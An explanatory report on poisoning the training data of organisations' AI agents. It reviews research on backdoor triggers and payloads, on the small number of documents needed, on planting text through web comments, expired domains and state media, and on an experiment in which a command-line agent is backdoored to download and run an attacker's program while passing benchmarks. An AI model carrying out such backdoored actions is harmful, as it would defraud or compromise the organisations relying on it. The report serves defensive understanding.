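# Data poisoning of the training pipelines behind organisations' AI agents

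## What data poisoning is and how an organisation's AI agent is trained

Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding training data so that the resulting AI system behaves as the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers corrupted a system that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. That attack made the system give wrong answers, as did later attacks on spam filters and a 2017 attack in which researchers taught an image classifier to mislabel any picture that carried a small patch.

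An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, browsing or sending messages. If an organisation gives an agent its accounts and permissions, poisoned training data can lead it to make a payment, delete a file or message an outsider. Where poisoned data can enter depends on how the agent was built, which usually involves several organisations.

### The training history of a purchasing agent

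A pump manufacturer might hand its routine purchasing to an AI agent that reads suppliers' quotes, compares prices, raises orders in the company's procurement software and emails the suppliers. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the software company ServiceNow, describes how such agents are usually built. A developer picks an existing model, often from a public repository, gathers recordings of an agent doing similar work, and trains the model further on them.

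That existing model began with pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which it learned to predict text taken mostly from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, for efficient training. To collect that much text, developers scrape a wide range of sources, and in most cases no single body controls all the data. A dataset may be little more than a list of links to other people's servers. Anyone who publishes on the web can therefore contribute training data, and an attacker may need only a small number of documents. But an outsider cannot control whether the text survives filtering or whether later training removes its effect, so Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team of the think tank IAPS, calls the tactic "spray and pray".

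The pump maker sees almost nothing of this stage. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers each year on their openness, put the average at 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, with training data among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Some of that fall may come from new indicators and newly included companies. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored around five times as many points as the others on the resources that go into a model, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Even when a developer scores well, its customers get a description of the data and cannot search the documents themselves.

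Many developers now add a stage called midtraining before they turn the model into an agent. They publish little about how they build it, but *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), from the chip maker NVIDIA, gives one of the few detailed recipes. The stage ran for up to 500 billion tokens. About 41% of the blend came from code changes that public GitHub projects had accepted, along with linked issues and review discussions. Another 10% consisted of traces, or recorded sequences of what an agent saw and did. The collection held over a million traces, some of them from earlier "teacher" models, and the AI search company Perplexity contributed a small portion of the agent data. The paper describes filters that catch shortcuts, unfinished runs, malformed tool calls and repetitive loops in the traces. These filters check quality, so a competent-looking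 trace with one planted action could pass them all.

The next stages, called post-training, turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. The pump maker may do some of this itself by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. It might use traces from its own past orders and buy others from a data vendor. The company can open every file in this dataset, which it can't do for the web text, but it can't see how the vendor's files were produced.

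Researchers disagree about how exposed this stage is. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assume that post-training data is usually privately curated and safe, so they consider an attacker who plants poison on the open web. Banerjee thinks an attacker would need an insider to reach post-training data, but adds that the insider could study the data filters and shape the poison to pass them. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an attacker could become one, though they concede that the practical feasibility is less well studied. Boisvert and colleagues are the least reassuring, because their attackers include a dishonest data supplier and an outsider who tampers with the web pages or tools that a teacher agent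 encounters while it is being recorded. The assumption that post-training data is safe seems more suited to a large laboratory with its own data staff than to a pump maker that buys traces.

The model that the company starts from may also be poisoned. Whoever publishes a checkpoint, a saved set of model weights that others can download and use, may have planted a behaviour in it. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit weights as they often can open-source software. The same concern applies to adapters, small files of extra weights that modify a model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the distribution of adapters as a separate kind of access, alongside tampering with data, direct access to weights, and fine-tuning services that accept uploads.

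In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the strategies that scored well. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI, describe a growing trade in practice environments. Outside firms sell these environments, many of them copies of commercial websites and applications, together with tasks and graders. Office work is a major growth area and includes accounting and procurement software, so our purchasing agent may have learned to raise orders in an imitation of the system it now uses. Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. Quality control over the people who write the tasks is hard, and one researcher wondered how a buyer can know that contractors are not using language models to do the work. Whoever writes the grader decides which behaviour earns a reward,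 and the pump maker will probably never learn who that was. The sellers do not always know how the laboratories use their environments either.

Training can continue after the agent starts work. Some developers build new training tasks from user data, and the pump maker might retrain its purchasing agent on last quarter's orders and its buyers' corrections. Suppliers wrote many of the emails in those records and employees made the corrections, so people inside and outside the company can influence the next version. The company holds these records and can inspect them. But if a vendor hosts the underlying model, the vendor can replace it with a newer one whose training the company knows even less about.

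### What an attacker can aim for

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. The trigger is the text or circumstance that sets it off, and the payload is the action the agent takes in response. Boisvert and colleagues define a backdoor through the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does given what it observes. The agent follows a malicious policy π† if the observation contains the trigger *t*, and the normal policy π* otherwise. The purchasing agent might place an order with the attacker's firm whenever a quote concerns one particular product line, and handle all other orders correctly. Li and colleagues found that researchers have used long templates, themes and cues in another language as triggers, as well as odd strings of characters, and they prefer to think of a trigger as a pattern of conditions.

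Souly and colleagues note that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor because nothing unusual happens until its trigger condition is met. Banerjee sees a trade-off for the attacker between reach and concealment. A backdoor that fires in many contexts would quite plausibly be found in testing before release, while one that waits for an obscure phrase is easier to hide but reaches few victims. This trade-off protects the general public more than it protects a single company, because an attacker who wants to defraud one pump maker doesn't need wide reach.

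Poisoning can also change an agent's general behaviour, without any trigger. Li and colleagues call one form of this "safety alignment drift", in which further training leaves a model refusing, for example, fewer harmful requests or more harmless ones. A purchasing agent whose general behaviour has shifted might favour one supplier in every close decision or grow careless about approval steps. Banerjee considers a broad political bias relatively easy to find, because it shows up across topics when evaluators question the model repeatedly. A slight preference for one supplier would be harder to spot, since the company would need to know what fair purchasing looked like in the same cases. Li and colleagues note that some attacks both plant a backdoor and change the model's general behaviour.

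Some attackers only want the system to work badly. In August 2026 TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reported on activists who hope to make chatbots useless by spoiling the data they learn from. For the pump maker, such poisoning would mean wrong quantities and missed discounts. Vassilev and colleagues observe that these attacks usually show up in standard performance measures because they degrade the whole model. Banerjee notes, however, that an attack may harm real work without lowering benchmark scores, and that a developer who notices a decline may struggle to find its source.

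### The rates that researchers report

The poison rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the agent takes the attacker's action. If an attacker supplied 100 of the 20,000 traces in the pump maker's fine-tuning set, the poison rate is 0.5%. If the trained agent then takes the attacker's action in 150 of 200 test trials with the trigger present, the attack success rate is 75%. Boisvert and colleagues report the attack success rate next to the task success rate, the share of assigned tasks that the agent completes. They call an attack stealthy when both are high, since people have little reason to inspect an agent that still does its job.

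Two more rates measure how well a detector finds poison in the data. The true-positive rate is the share of poisoned items it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean items it wrongly flags. Suppose the company had run a detector before training, and it flagged 80 of the 100 poisoned traces and 398 of the 19,900 clean ones. Its true-positive rate would be 80% and its false-positive rate 2%. Only about one in six of the 478 flagged traces would be poisoned, so a human reviewer would mostly be reading false alarms. If the company threw out everything flagged, 20 poisoned traces would remain, about 0.1% of the data left. It would take an experiment to find out whether 20 are enough to plant a backdoor.

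### Attacks that leave the training untouched

Newspapers and researchers also use the word "poisoning" for attacks that do not involve training. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), for example, uses it both for corrupting a model during training and for corrupting an agent's memory or retrieved knowledge while the agent is in use. The two kinds of attack require different remedies.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in what a model reads while in use. For example, a supplier could hide a sentence in a quote that tells the purchasing agent to ignore cheaper offers. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from data poisoning by what the attacker controls, which is part of the training data in poisoning and a document or web page that the model reads at runtime in injection. Injection works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel.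 It doesn't change the model's weights, and the agent returns to normal once the text is no longer in its context.

Many agents also keep notes between sessions, and an attacker can tamper with those. In an interview for *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia explained that an assistant may recall a planted fact or instruction weeks later, in a conversation that has nothing to do with the attacker. Retrieved documents carry a similar risk. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system looks up passages in a company's files and gives them to the model, so a false price list can mislead the agent for as long as it stays in the files. The company can find and delete a poisoned note or document, but to remove a behaviour stored in the model's weights, it has to retrain or replace the model.

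Prompt injection and data poisoning overlap in two ways. First, if a teacher agent obeys a hidden instruction while a developer is recording its work, the recorded mistake can enter the training set. Boisvert and colleagues stress that a temporary injection then becomes a lasting tendency in the new model. Second, the trigger for a backdoor can arrive the same way as an injection, in an email or on a web page. The trigger need not contain any instruction, because the model has already learned what to do, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands in incoming text may miss it.

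### What delegation changes

A chatbot with a backdoor does harm when a person acts on its bad advice, but the purchasing agent can act itself, because it holds the company's credentials and the procurement system accepts its orders as the company's own. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker can use a hijacked agent to run arbitrary code or steal data, for example. Such actions may use legitimate tools. In experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, agents leaked data through the kind of outbound call that many business integrations make, and only the timing and contents of the calls were wrong. They add that if a company blocks outbound traffic, a backdoor could instead make the agent change permissions, delete data, or send emails through an approved account.

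Repetition also favours the attacker. Hu and colleagues argue that a deployed agent meets a trigger over many turns and many users, and that the attacker needs only one success. They therefore let the agent attempt each test prompt 32 times and count the prompt as a success if any attempt contains the payload. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A backdoor that fires on only 2% of occasions would have about a 48% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts, and about a 98% chance in 200. Real encounters are not fully independent, so these figures are only a guide, but readers should check whether a study reports success per attempt or over many attempts. A buyer who approves every order has a chance to catch an unusual one, but a company that delegates purchasing to save labour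 will not want a buyer to look at every order.

The pump maker then bears the loss, even though it didn't choose any of the web pages or write any of the practice tasks. Other organisations may be affected too. Boisvert and colleagues warn that a single compromised base model or data-collection pipeline could carry a backdoor into thousands of deployments. They infer this from how few suppliers the AI industry depends on.

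## Poisoned web pages in pretraining data

Web text is an obvious target for an attacker who wants wide reach, because many agents share the same few base models. An outsider's page enters a developer's corpus, the text that a model learns from, only if a crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically) finds it and the developer's filters don't remove it.

### How an outsider's text gets into a corpus

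Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether this was realistic for large public datasets and found two weaknesses in how people shared them.

Some image datasets consist of links to pictures on other people's websites. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and replace the harmless pictures that the dataset's curators linked to. Carlini and colleagues priced the expired domains behind ten such datasets and calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images, for $60. They also bought a few domains from each dataset, returned error messages in place of pictures, and counted more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker could have poisoned.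 In a test on their own machines, swapping 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of LAION-400M) made an image model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The second weakness concerned Wikipedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and any bad edit that is live when a copy is made stays in that copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker with good timing could have got edits into 6.5% of English articles, with a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They doubted that anyone would reach these figures in practice, because Wikipedia can limit the rate of edits and ban abusive IP addresses.

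After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began publishing cryptographic hashes, which let a downloader detect and discard any image that has changed. Harmless changes such as resizing also alter the hash, so this check also rejects some usable images. In one older collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The researchers also searched two of the datasets for evidence that someone had already used the expired-domain attack. They found one suspicious domain, and its new owner was only showing advertisements.

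Ordinary crawled text is a harder target, because the attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will collect or what the filters will remove. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text that a stranger leaves in the comment section of somebody else's website. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web from which many developers draw their training text, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of such pages they replaced real comments with test comments, so nothing went onto a live site. They then ran the copies through the text extraction and filtering steps behind Dolma 3, an openly documented training dataset. Extraction preserved 71.9% of the test comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still carried one passed all the filters. The chance that a given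 page ends up in the corpus with the planted text is the product of the three figures:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is 0.13%, or about 13 pages in every 10,000 (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%). Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison somewhat overstates the attacker's reach, because it assumes that they have posted on every page with a comment section. The 3.4% also includes sites that may require an account or block automated posting, so Graf and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the attacker's opportunity. They tested one filtering pipeline, and the major laboratories' pipelines may be stricter or looser.

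The filters did not seem to detect the planted comments. They passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not regard as significant. The team found that advertisements would be a poor way to plant poison, because Common Crawl saves a page's code before the adverts load, so their text never reaches the archive. They also tested synthetic rewriting, in which a language model rephrases web text before training. Rewriting removed the poison signal from gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims planted to change a model's beliefs. It is therefore less effective against an attacker who wants a model to favour a company than against one who wants it to break down.

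### The 250-document experiment

An attacker gains little by getting some text into a corpus if the model must be trained on millions of copies. Researchers had usually expressed the amount of poisoned text needed as a share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether that share was the right measure.

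Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and repeated every combination three times to allow for chance, which made 72 models.

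The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it in a freshly pretrained model, whereas many other backdoors can be measured reliably only after further training. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

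With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor did not reliably take hold in models of any size. With 250, it took hold in every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The models acquired it after training on roughly the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between. Results were most similar across sizes with 500 documents. Greater size gave no protection. With 250 documents, according to the charts in Anthropic's summary, the 600-million-parameter model ended with the weakest effect, a rise of about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models.

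Souly and colleagues then tested whether the result also held beyond gibberish. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often, even though the poison rate varied from 0.1% to 5%. The model needed somewhat more poisoned examples in total when many of them were in the same training batch (the group of examples behind a single update to the weights). The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates, but they leave this for others to investigate.

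They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the stage that the pump maker might carry out itself. The backdoor made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The fine-tuned model still refused such requests without the trigger and performed about as well as before on standard tests. When the number of poisoned examples was fixed, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, and the team saw the same in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

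### Why a fixed count changes the arithmetic

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.007% of the smallest dataset, which had 6 billion tokens, and 0.00016% of the largest, which had 260 billion. An earlier pretraining study had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data. The table compares that assumption with the fixed count of 250 documents.

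| Size of dataset | Documents needed at a 0.1% poison rate | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens | about 3,600 | 0.007% |
| 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

In the measured results, an attacker needed the same 250 documents to poison the largest dataset as the smallest, although the largest was 43 times the size, so developers can't count on growth to dilute the poison. Growth may even help attackers, because a developer who collects more of the web gives outsiders more places to leave text. Souly and colleagues suggest that dilution fails because larger models read more clean text but also learn from fewer examples, and the two effects roughly cancel out. The poison rate alone is therefore a poor guide to danger. A company told that 0.001% of a corpus is suspect also needs to know how many documents that is.

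Graf and colleagues combined this count with their own survival estimate. At a 0.13% chance per page, an attacker would have to attempt about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned ones, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. The calculation probably makes the attack look easier than it is, because Souly's poisoned documents were mostly poison and were 1,680 tokens each, whereas the test comments averaged under 38 words on pages about something else. Neither team tested whether 250 short comments would plant a backdoor.

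Anthropic notes in its summary that attackers' main difficulty was already getting their material into a training set at all, rather than the number of poisoned documents they needed. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer.

### Limits, and what later experiments add

Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of simple behaviours, and Anthropic describes the pretraining backdoors as low-stakes. Earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety training. Souly and colleagues list harmful agent actions as a subject for future work. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, while Llama 3.1 405B, already an old open model, has about thirty times as many. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, and they say they have not demonstrated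 a complete attack.

A later experiment supports the emphasis on counts but found a much higher threshold. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of fine-tuned agents that make hidden tool calls, trained a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples. It counted a backdoor as installed only if the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, whatever the amount of clean data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near the threshold, the result depended on the random seed. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than Souly's hundredfold range. It seems safest to treat 250 as a result about one easy behaviour, since a harder one may need more.

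Clean data can also help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found sets of poisoned fine-tuning examples that failed to teach a backdoor by themselves but taught it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which of their features goes with the bad behaviour. The clean examples share every feature except the trigger, so the model can learn to associate the behaviour with the trigger. This makes judging training examples one at a time less reliable. Similarly, in *SilentCall*, clean data kept the backdoor hidden by keeping it conditional on its trigger.

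The evidence on whether backdoors survive later clean training is mixed. In Souly's language-switching experiment, continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on data with 2% poison gave an attack success rate above 90%. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then switched the backdoor off in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that backdoors planted in pretraining could survive clean post-training. Developers therefore can't assume that later training will remove a backdoor planted through web text.

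An experiment by Graf and colleagues on preferences between rival companies is the closest to the pump maker's interests. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing small amounts of planted praise for one firm over a competitor, then measured which of two otherwise identical sentences each model gave the higher probability. A clean 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the favoured firm's sentence higher 52.5% of the time, close to chance. Without any trigger, the figure was 71.5% when 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned and 63.7% when only 0.001% were.

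Clean fine-tuning on chat and safety data then removed most of the shift. Afterwards, the most heavily poisoned 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favoured firm 54.0% of the time, against 51.3% for its clean counterpart. The smallest model kept around 40% of the original shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The small remainder may be noise, because there were only 20 test items for each pair of companies. The researchers measured the likelihood of sentences and did not ask an agent to choose a supplier, so the effect on a purchasing agent might be smaller or larger.

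### State-linked text

Several groups outside the laboratory have already published large amounts of web text that may end up in training data. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites. Riddle, an online publication about Russia, cites an investigation by the American Sunlight Project, which found that the sites publish about three million articles a year and have almost no human readers. The investigators concluded that the articles are really meant for AI systems, a practice now called "LLM grooming". This conclusion is a reasonable inference from the lack of human readers.

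Reports about the network often fail to distinguish a chatbot's training data from the pages it looks up while answering. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training, but the article quotes NewsGuard, the company behind the investigation, as describing an effort to infiltrate chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning the pages they look up. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. In another audit, reported by UTS (2025), a university in Sydney, researchers put 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked themes to four chatbots and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, while 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. Researchers asked the chatbots different questions in the two audits, which may explain much of the gap. Neither audit can show whether a model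 learned a claim in training or had just retrieved it online, so neither demonstrates poisoning in the sense used here.

There is better evidence that the text has entered places where developers collect data. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, worked with the Finnish company CheckFirst on *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), which found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that X users attach to posts. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab searched the Common Crawl archive. It held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. A single monthly release contains about two billion pages, and developers filter the archive before they train on it.

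DFRLab tested whether such text had reached a trained model by giving Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it could supply the rest. The test was not useful for Pravda, because most of the network's output appeared after the model's training data ends in December 2023. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed biological weapons laboratories. It could not do the same for a site from Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Common Crawl had archived many pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese operation, without their text, which appears only after a browser runs the page's code.

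The tests support a narrower conclusion than DFRLab's, which is that training data "has already been compromised" and that the Pravda material will almost certainly skew future models. A model that recites an RT article must have been trained on it, probably many times, but a recitation prompted with the article's first sentence doesn't show whether the model's answers to ordinary questions have changed. RT also presumably wrote the article for human readers.

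The clearest demonstration that state-produced text can change a model comes from China, though the state may not have been trying to poison models. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl, with a large set of news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64% of its Chinese-language part, shared long passages with these articles. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking official domains would leave most of the text in place.

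The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its original data, on different sets of Chinese documents, and then applied ordinary English-language post-training. When asked in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, which suggests that the scripted wording had an influence beyond that of the subject matter. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those that share characters with Chinese.

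The researchers produced the change in this experiment themselves, by feeding the model the articles in a concentrated dose at the end of pretraining. They can't know how closely that resembles commercial practice, and their evidence on commercial models is indirect. Nine assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China and judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, while for questions on other subjects they did no better than chance. Across 37 countries, models also tended to give answers more favourable to governments with tight media control when asked in the national language. Waight and colleagues think state influence on training data best explains the whole pattern, though each finding has other possible explanations. They believe the influence has so far been unintentional, but worry that governments will now see a reason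 to seek it deliberately.

### Activists and AI crawlers

The activists who feed bad data to AI crawlers are open about their intentions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied their tools and followed the output towards training data. The Poison Fountain service generates text and code with deliberate errors, which website owners can pass on to visiting crawlers. Nepenthes and Iocaine are "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste its time. Data poisoning is uncommon even among AI's opponents, accounting for 4.6% of the 3,312 anti-AI actions that the researchers identified on Reddit. The developer wrote more than half of the posts in Poison Fountain's own forum, where claims that the tool works were more than twice as common as doubts.

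Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that serve the output of such tools. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and most of the rest was tarpit text. All three sites belonged to people who had built the tools. The researchers checked one independent Poison Fountain site and found nothing from it in the archive. They also searched part of FineWeb, a widely used pretraining dataset, and found one page of Nepenthes text among more than 443 million documents.

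The filters might not stop a larger effort. The researchers checked a sample of Poison Fountain's code by hand and found defects in 66.5% of it, yet 93.6% of the code passed a public filtering pipeline for programming data, against 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Its prose fared less evenly, with survival rates from 0.1% to 50.8% depending on the pipeline. Zhang and colleagues found that the pipelines respond to the form of a document and do not check whether its contents are true or its code works. Poison from three published attacks, all with known effects on models, also passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of its clean counterparts. (How far purpose-built detectors improve on this is a matter for the section on cleaning data.)

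Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of the material, so the campaign's effect on AI systems remains unknown. Poison Fountain's 14 archived documents are not directly comparable with Souly's 250, because Souly's documents all trained a model to give the same response to the same trigger, while Poison Fountain produces a different mixture of errors on each request, so a model has no single behaviour to learn. The code results also depend on someone uploading the output to public repositories, as one activist tool already does. NVIDIA's midtraining recipe drew on code changes that public projects had accepted, so a project's maintainers would have to accept faulty code before it could reach an agent trained that way.

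## A command-line agent compromised through its pretraining data

Most experiments on poisoned web text have produced models that write something wrong. A company that runs an agent also needs to know whether the poison can survive later training stages and cause the agent to take a harmful action on one of the company's machines.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test whether pretraining poison survives later training, though it used chatbots rather than agents. The team pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on web text that was 0.1% poison, then trained them on clean examples of helpful and safe conversation. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the chatbot produce gibberish, another made it repeat confidential instructions from its prompt, and the third made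 it prefer a chosen product or false fact. The safety training overwrote the fourth, a backdoor meant to make the chatbot answer harmful requests.

Hu and colleagues asked the same question about an agent that answers requests by writing commands for the command line, the text interface through which programmers run programs and manage files. The payload was a fixed command that would download a program from the attacker's server and run it on the user's machine.

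### How the experiment worked

The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb. In the main runs, 0.1% of the tokens (about 100 million) were poison. The document counts that Hu and colleagues give for smaller doses suggest that this was roughly 500,000 short documents. Some of the poison imitated chat transcripts, and some was ordinary prose that presented the link between trigger and payload as a fact.

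Each model then went through three stages of clean post-training. The first used about 150,000 examples of terminal work, general assistance and safe answers, the second used about 9,400 pairs of better and worse responses, and the third was reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks with answers that a program could check. Hu and colleagues repeated each of the main poisoned runs with three random seeds, and put one unpoisoned model of each size through the same stages as a control.

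The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. One was a string of characters that doesn't occur in normal writing, so an attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent will read it, much as in prompt injection. The other was ordinary text that comes up in the work of a targeted organisation. An employee's request can set off this second kind, even if the attacker has no access to the organisation's systems.

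For each trigger, the team wrote about 1,000 new requests and had the agent answer each one 32 times. They counted an answer as a hit if the payload appeared anywhere in it, and they did not run the commands. They used another AI model to check a sample of payloads from the agents trained on prose poison. It classed 98.5% of the payloads for the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those for the rare string as commands that would have worked as written. The experiment therefore showed only that the agents write harmful commands. In real use, the software that carries out an agent's actions (the harness) would run such a command unless some control stopped it.

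### What the finished agents did

The table gives attack success rates after all the training for the prose poison at a 0.1% poison rate. Each figure is the average of three runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one hit in 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
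| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2%) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1%) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |

In the 4-billion-parameter model, after the first clean training stage, the ordinary trigger worked about as well on variants that no poisoned document contained (92.0%) as on variants from the poison (92.2%). The model had evidently learned a general pattern, so a company could not protect itself with a list of the exact wordings found in the poison.

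It is harder to say why the ordinary trigger did so much better than the rare string (92.7% against 10.5%). The researchers tested the two on different kinds of request, which may explain some of the gap. The rare string appeared beside routine jobs such as searching files and reading logs, and the researchers had removed any request to download or install something in case it acted as a trigger by itself. The ordinary text appeared in requests to set up a system, where fetching and running a program is fairly natural.

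Hu and colleagues also did not test the setup requests without the ordinary trigger, so the backdoor might fire on some of them. If it does, it would be both more dangerous and easier to find. In the controls they did run, the finished agents never wrote the payload on 300 ordinary terminal tasks with no trigger, and they wrote it in at most 0.06% of answers to the rare-string requests with the trigger removed. The unpoisoned models never wrote it, but they had no way to learn the address of the attacker's server.

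Standard tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five common benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. After post-training, the models with prose poison chose the right program to run in 67.2% of terminal tasks, against 64.6% for the clean model. They wrote exactly the expected command in 11.5% of tasks, against 11.9%. These scores also show that the agents were weak by the standards of 2026. They wrote one command per request, whereas a commercial agent may work on a task for hours.

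### One try, 32 tries and smaller doses

The 32-try rate is the relevant measure for an attacker who gets many chances. The right-hand column of the table is a better guide to a single encounter. The largest model wrote the payload about half the time when its input contained the ordinary trigger, and less than one time in 50 when its input contained the rare string.

Comparing the two columns also shows that hits cluster in certain requests. In one 4-billion-parameter run, 3.96% of single tries with the rare string succeeded. If every request had the same chance of success, the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ would predict at least one hit in 32 tries for about 73% of requests, but the measured figure was 20.0%. Four in five requests never produced the payload in 32 tries, while some of the others must have produced it often. An attacker therefore gains less from repetition than the formula implies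 if the agent keeps getting the same kind of request, and more if its work is varied.

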